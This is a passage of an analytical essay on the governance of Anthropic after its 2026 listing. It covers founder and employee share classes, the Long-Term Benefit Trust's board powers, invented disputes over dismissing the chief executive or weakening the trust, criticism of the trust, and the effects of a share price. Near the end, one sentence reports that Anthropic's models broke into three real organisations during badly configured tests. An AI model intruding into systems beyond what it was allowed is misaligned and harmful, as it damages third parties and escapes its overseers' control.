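The general votes decide matters that go to all shareholders, including the election of directors outside the trust's majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' power and the trust's should not be added together as percentages of one vote. The founders have no vote on the directors the trust elects, and the trust has no vote on most other questions.

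Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one director. If the board still has seven seats, the founders' 50.1% should now let them fill that seat and the two that Dario and Daniela Amodei occupied. Outside investors have lost a guaranteed voice on the board, although in return they could sell their shares more easily. In the filing, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

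Lichtenberg also describes the Public Benefit Fund, which received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund and the trust both exist for the public's benefit but have opposite rights, since the fund has a great deal of money and no general votes. Anthropic's trustees therefore avoid the conflict that Hershey's trustees faced, because if they delay a model and the share price falls, the loss does not reduce any budget of theirs.

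### How seven founders cast one vote

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, regardless of how many ordinary shares they own. A majority normally decides how the company's Class F share votes, though some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need at least two of the other five to agree with them. Anthropic's founder control is quite different from Mark Zuckerberg's or Elon Musk's, because the other founders can outvote one who becomes reckless.

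If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% against it, the founders' 50.1% divides the same way, and the proposal fails by 60% to 40%.

The rule may work against safety measures. Suppose the founders are divided over a proposal that would protect the public but reduce the company's value by 5%. Its supporters need four votes to pass it. Its opponents need only prevent a majority, because the decision then goes to outside shareholders, who will probably reject the proposal because they have the least reason to accept the loss.

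Each founder also holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of it. A decision that lowered the share price by 5% would cost a founder about $1 billion, made up of $200 million they planned to keep and $800 million they planned to donate. The pledge gives the founders less personal reason to oppose a delay, but those who think their donations will do a lot of good have another reason to oppose one.

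Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still have a say over the Class F share. Two per cent of 243 million shares would be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

The arrangement has no expiry date, but the process of ending it starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that the company then waits another 450 days before taking back the Class F share without payment, so the founders' control could last about a year and a half after their number fell below three. If exactly three founders remained, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to perpetual founder control applies here, even though a group holds the control.

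Anthropic at least told investors about the terms before selling them shares. The Legal 500 contrasts this with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public and ended up in court. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 will find it harder to complain that the terms changed after they bought.

After the founders' control ends, Class A shareholders will decide the general votes and the trust will keep its right to appoint directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need several annual elections to replace even the directors shareholders elect. The trust should therefore become more important as the founders leave, and its early appointments matter partly because they give it practice for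 that period.

### What employees can vote on

Class E is the clearest example so far of a frontier developer giving votes to people because they work there, but it does not give them the power over the board that Griffin proposes. Anthropic states on the cover of its registration statement that Class E votes "only on certain limited matters".

Other descriptions suggest what those matters might be. Popular AI refers to votes on "specified protections". Before the filing became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. More importantly, Thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

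All three descriptions would fit a rule under which the founders need the employees' agreement to change the trust's powers. If that is how Class E works, employees could stop the founders from weakening the trust. But the trustees would not have final authority over the trust's powers. The founders and employees, who all work or used to work at the company, could together change the powers of the body that is supposed to oversee it from outside.

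Thezvi also reports that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An early employee who has pledged a million shares could have about 100 times as many votes as a recent recruit who has pledged 10,000. An employee who has pledged none would have little say, even if she ran the tests that found a problem with a model.

Tying votes to donations is an attempt to address the conflict of interest that employee shareholders face. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and has pledged 80% of them. If a delay lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000 of her own money and her chosen charities lose $400,000. A colleague with the same shares and no pledge would personally lose $500,000. However, she may care a great deal about the charities and could vote against the delay for their sake.

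The formula also gives most influence to people who joined early and received large grants of shares. They probably share the founders' outlook, so they are less likely than the average employee to disagree with them. A rule of one vote per employee would give more weight to recent recruits, though it would let managers influence the result by hiring.

Employees will lose these votes when the founders lose theirs, because Class E expires with Class F. United's unions lost their vetoes when the employees' stake fell below a fixed level. Anthropic's employees could lose their votes when several founders retire, even if no employee has sold shares.

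### An invented dispute: the trust wants a new chief executive

If the trustees concluded that the chief executive had ignored a serious warning about a model and should be dismissed, they would have to work through the board. NDTV Profit explains that they cannot dismiss him themselves because the trust has power only over its own directors.

The trustees' first difficulty is reaching agreement. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy, so they could split evenly. If at least three agree, they can ask the directors they appointed to remove the chief executive. If seven directors are present and the trust's four appointees vote together, the board removes him by four votes to three.

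If one of the trust's seats is empty, a vote to dismiss the chief executive could split three to three. He presumably could not break a tie about his own job, but a motion ordinarily fails without a majority, so the vacancy would make an incumbent harder to remove.

One of the four directors might also refuse. The trustees can remove that director and appoint another, but the new director must decide for herself, because directors owe their duties to the company and cannot simply follow the trustees' instructions. She would join during a crisis and depend on the company's managers for most of her information. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had years of experience on the board and still could not explain their decision well enough to keep the staff's support.

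Thezvi calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the others. If another body must approve whoever fills it, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. It would then need that body's cooperation to dismiss a chief executive, and calling the trust's directors a majority would exaggerate its independence.

Even after being dismissed, the former chief executive would keep some power. If he also held a board seat outside the trust's control, he could remain a director until shareholders removed him, and Founder LLC has a majority of the votes on his removal. He might also keep his vote inside Founder LLC, depending on whether he still qualified as a founder under its rules.

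The founders could respond by threatening to leave, perhaps with many of the staff. If thezvi is right about Class E, they could also ask Anthropic's employees to vote with them to overrule the trust, a legal option that OpenAI's employees lacked. A vote would be less damaging than a mass resignation, and it could be easier to win because supporters of the chief executive could vote for him without risking their jobs.

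### An invented dispute: the founders want to weaken the trust

Suppose the founders want to reduce the trust's seats from four to three because they think the trustees do not understand the technology. At least four founders would have to agree, or more if Founder LLC's rules require a larger majority for this kind of decision.

A Delaware company's board must normally propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. The trust's four directors could refuse to propose one, but they might agree with the founders, because they work with the founders regularly and see the trustees less often. In that case the trustees would need to replace at least one director before the board met.

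If the board approved the change, the Class F share would carry the general vote, leaving the trust's own consent as the remaining obstacle. In its review of the September 2026 charter, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed.

Loops inferred that any way to end the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. This is consistent with the failsafe for stockholders that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, which Anthropic justified at the time by calling the trust an experiment.

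The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from an older charter, in force in late 2025, which set out two routes. One required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the Class T shares. The other required agreement from the holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the first series of preferred shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. AI Lab Watch reproduces the charter's wording in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

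Either route may no longer apply. Preferred shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a company goes public, so the second route is very unlikely to have survived unchanged. Anthropic also amended the charter in September and planned further changes for the listing. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the trust's share, and thezvi's reading suggests that these conditions now involve the founders and employees.

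The effect of an 85% rule would depend on whether it counted the new Class F share. If it did, the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 points from Class A's 49.9%, or about 70% of the Class A shares. Their own Class A shares would provide some of that. Shareholders who wanted to protect the trust could block the change with just over 30% of the Class A votes. If the rule left Class F out, the founders would need 85% of the Class A votes, and just over 15% would be enough to block the change.

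Whatever the formula, investors may not be much of an obstacle to weakening the trust, and they would probably support it if the trust had just delayed a profitable model. Employees would be a better safeguard if they cared about the trust's independence, but they would find it hardest to defend during a dispute between the trustees and popular founders.

Founders who wanted to weaken the trust might not need a vote. They could propose friendly candidates for the board, argue against difficult ones and let the trustees take their time. There is no evidence that Anthropic's founders did this after Kreps resigned. But for several months in 2026, the directors chosen by the trust were not a majority of those serving, even though the trust's rights had not changed.

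### Criticism of the trust

Critics have long suspected that the trust is weaker than it looks. AI Lab Watch called Anthropic's public description of the failsafe "odd and misleading" if it referred to the thresholds in the charter. It allowed that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead, which publishing the agreement would have settled.

Loops makes the same request and also asks for a separate Voting Agreement to which the trust seems to be a party. This agreement might limit whom the trustees can appoint, though that is only a guess. If it does, other people could influence the choice of directors even if the trust formally appoints a majority of the board.

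Enforcement is another weakness. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust, but they would have little reason to sue over a risky model that was profitable.

Thezvi objects to the choice of trustees, which he thinks makes the trust look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Lichtenberg's list of the four trustees in October 2026 supports him, since none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was known mainly for AI safety work. He later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

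The trustees may not need to be specialists. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with poor information, and Narasimhan, whom the trustees appointed to the board, comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But a trustee who cannot interpret a safety test has to rely on someone who can. If that person works for Anthropic, the trust still depends on the company's judgment, even though it is financially independent of the company.

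The trustees' role also keeps them away from operational details. Popular AI notes that, under the filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so their role is to choose directors and offer advice. Two of the directors they chose, Liddell and Narasimhan, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to The Standard. That committee is probably the trustees' best source of information, though it had only two members for a company with thousands of staff.

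However, according to the same account, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust's power therefore made it easier for a founder to help choose and supervise directors.

Anthropic answers these criticisms by saying that the trustees have no money at stake and are independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside investors'. In the filing, it also says it needs to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is a fair reason to keep a new kind of trust open to amendment. If trustees became incompetent, or fought among themselves as Tata's did, a company that couldn't replace them could be stuck for years.

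The reply explains why a failsafe exists but does not justify keeping its terms private. Some early critics doubted that the trust would ever have real power, and that part of the criticism was answered when it reached a majority in April 2026. The more persistent problem is that the trust depends to some extent on the company for almost everything it needs to use this power well, including information, legal enforcement and people willing to serve as directors.

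### Three decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. It dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

An earlier version of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees should at least have known about this one in advance. Anthropic does not appear to have published their advice. The trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board, so its directors could not have forced a different result. The trustees may well have agreed with the change, since a pause by one company could let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change removed a promise that they could have held the company to, and outsiders cannot tell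 whether they tried to preserve it.

In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The trust reportedly advised the company on limiting the release. This is the nearest thing to a public example of the trust doing its job, but its role is only partly known. Anthropic's managers had their own reasons for caution, including the damage to the company's reputation if criminals had used the model, and they might have limited the release without the trust's advice.

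On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. A month earlier it had admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The trust's part in the pause is unknown. The trust's directors held half of the occupied board seats at the time, so they could not have imposed a pause on managers without another director's support.

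Nobody has testified about Anthropic's trust the way Zico Kolter has about OpenAI's safety committee. In all three of Anthropic's decisions, managers seem to have wanted the outcome the company announced. The trust's most important test would be a decision in which the managers wanted to go ahead and the trustees did not.

### What a traded share price may change

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs from its public offering and the accompanying private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Early press reports put the figure at $107 billion. Together with Anthropic's existing cash, the $117 billion would cover more than three years of computing payments at the current annual rate, though those payments will rise steeply. For a while at least, its directors could delay a model without worrying that the company would run out of cash.

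Some of the money came from companies that also do business with Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google's purchase brought in about $10 billion and halved the $20 billion in financing that Google had agreed to offer later. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. These firms gain if Anthropic buys more computing power and if its shares rise, so they have two reasons to prefer faster growth.

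The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.91 the next day, a fall of about 20%. An employee with 50,000 shares would have lost more than $1.1 million on paper in two days, without any decision by the trust. Such swings could make staff less sensitive to the cost of a single delay, since they would lose as much in an ordinary bad week. A live share price could also make them more sensitive, because they can now see within minutes how investors react to a safety announcement.

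Departing employees of a publicly traded company are freer to speak than OpenAI's former staff were, because they can sell their shares on Nasdaq once any restrictions expire. The Legal 500 describes staged lock-ups, which stop insiders from selling all their shares immediately after a listing. An employee who has sold her shares can criticise the company without fear of losing them, but she will also have less influence over it.

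The listing also makes it easier for staff to sue over the public benefit duty, since the $2 million minimum holding came to about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Many early employees probably own that many, and others could combine their shares. Staff who sued would probably lose, but the threat of a lawsuit might make the board keep better records of its safety decisions.

A falling share price could put pressure on the trustees by making it harder to recruit and keep researchers. If Anthropic promises a researcher $2 million in shares over four years and the price halves, the shares she has yet to receive are worth half as much, and a competitor can offer to make up the difference. Managers could truthfully tell the trustees that the company would lose some of its best safety researchers if there were another delay. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem suddenly in 2023. At Anthropic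 it could develop gradually, without an open letter or a single moment when the trustees had to decide whether to give way.

Anthropic has warned investors that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning should make it harder for shareholders to claim that a cautious decision surprised them. But thezvi interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. Trustees who wanted a long pause without an industry agreement would have the legal power to look for directors who supported the pause, but they would be asking those directors to abandon the business plan on which investors had just bought their shares.
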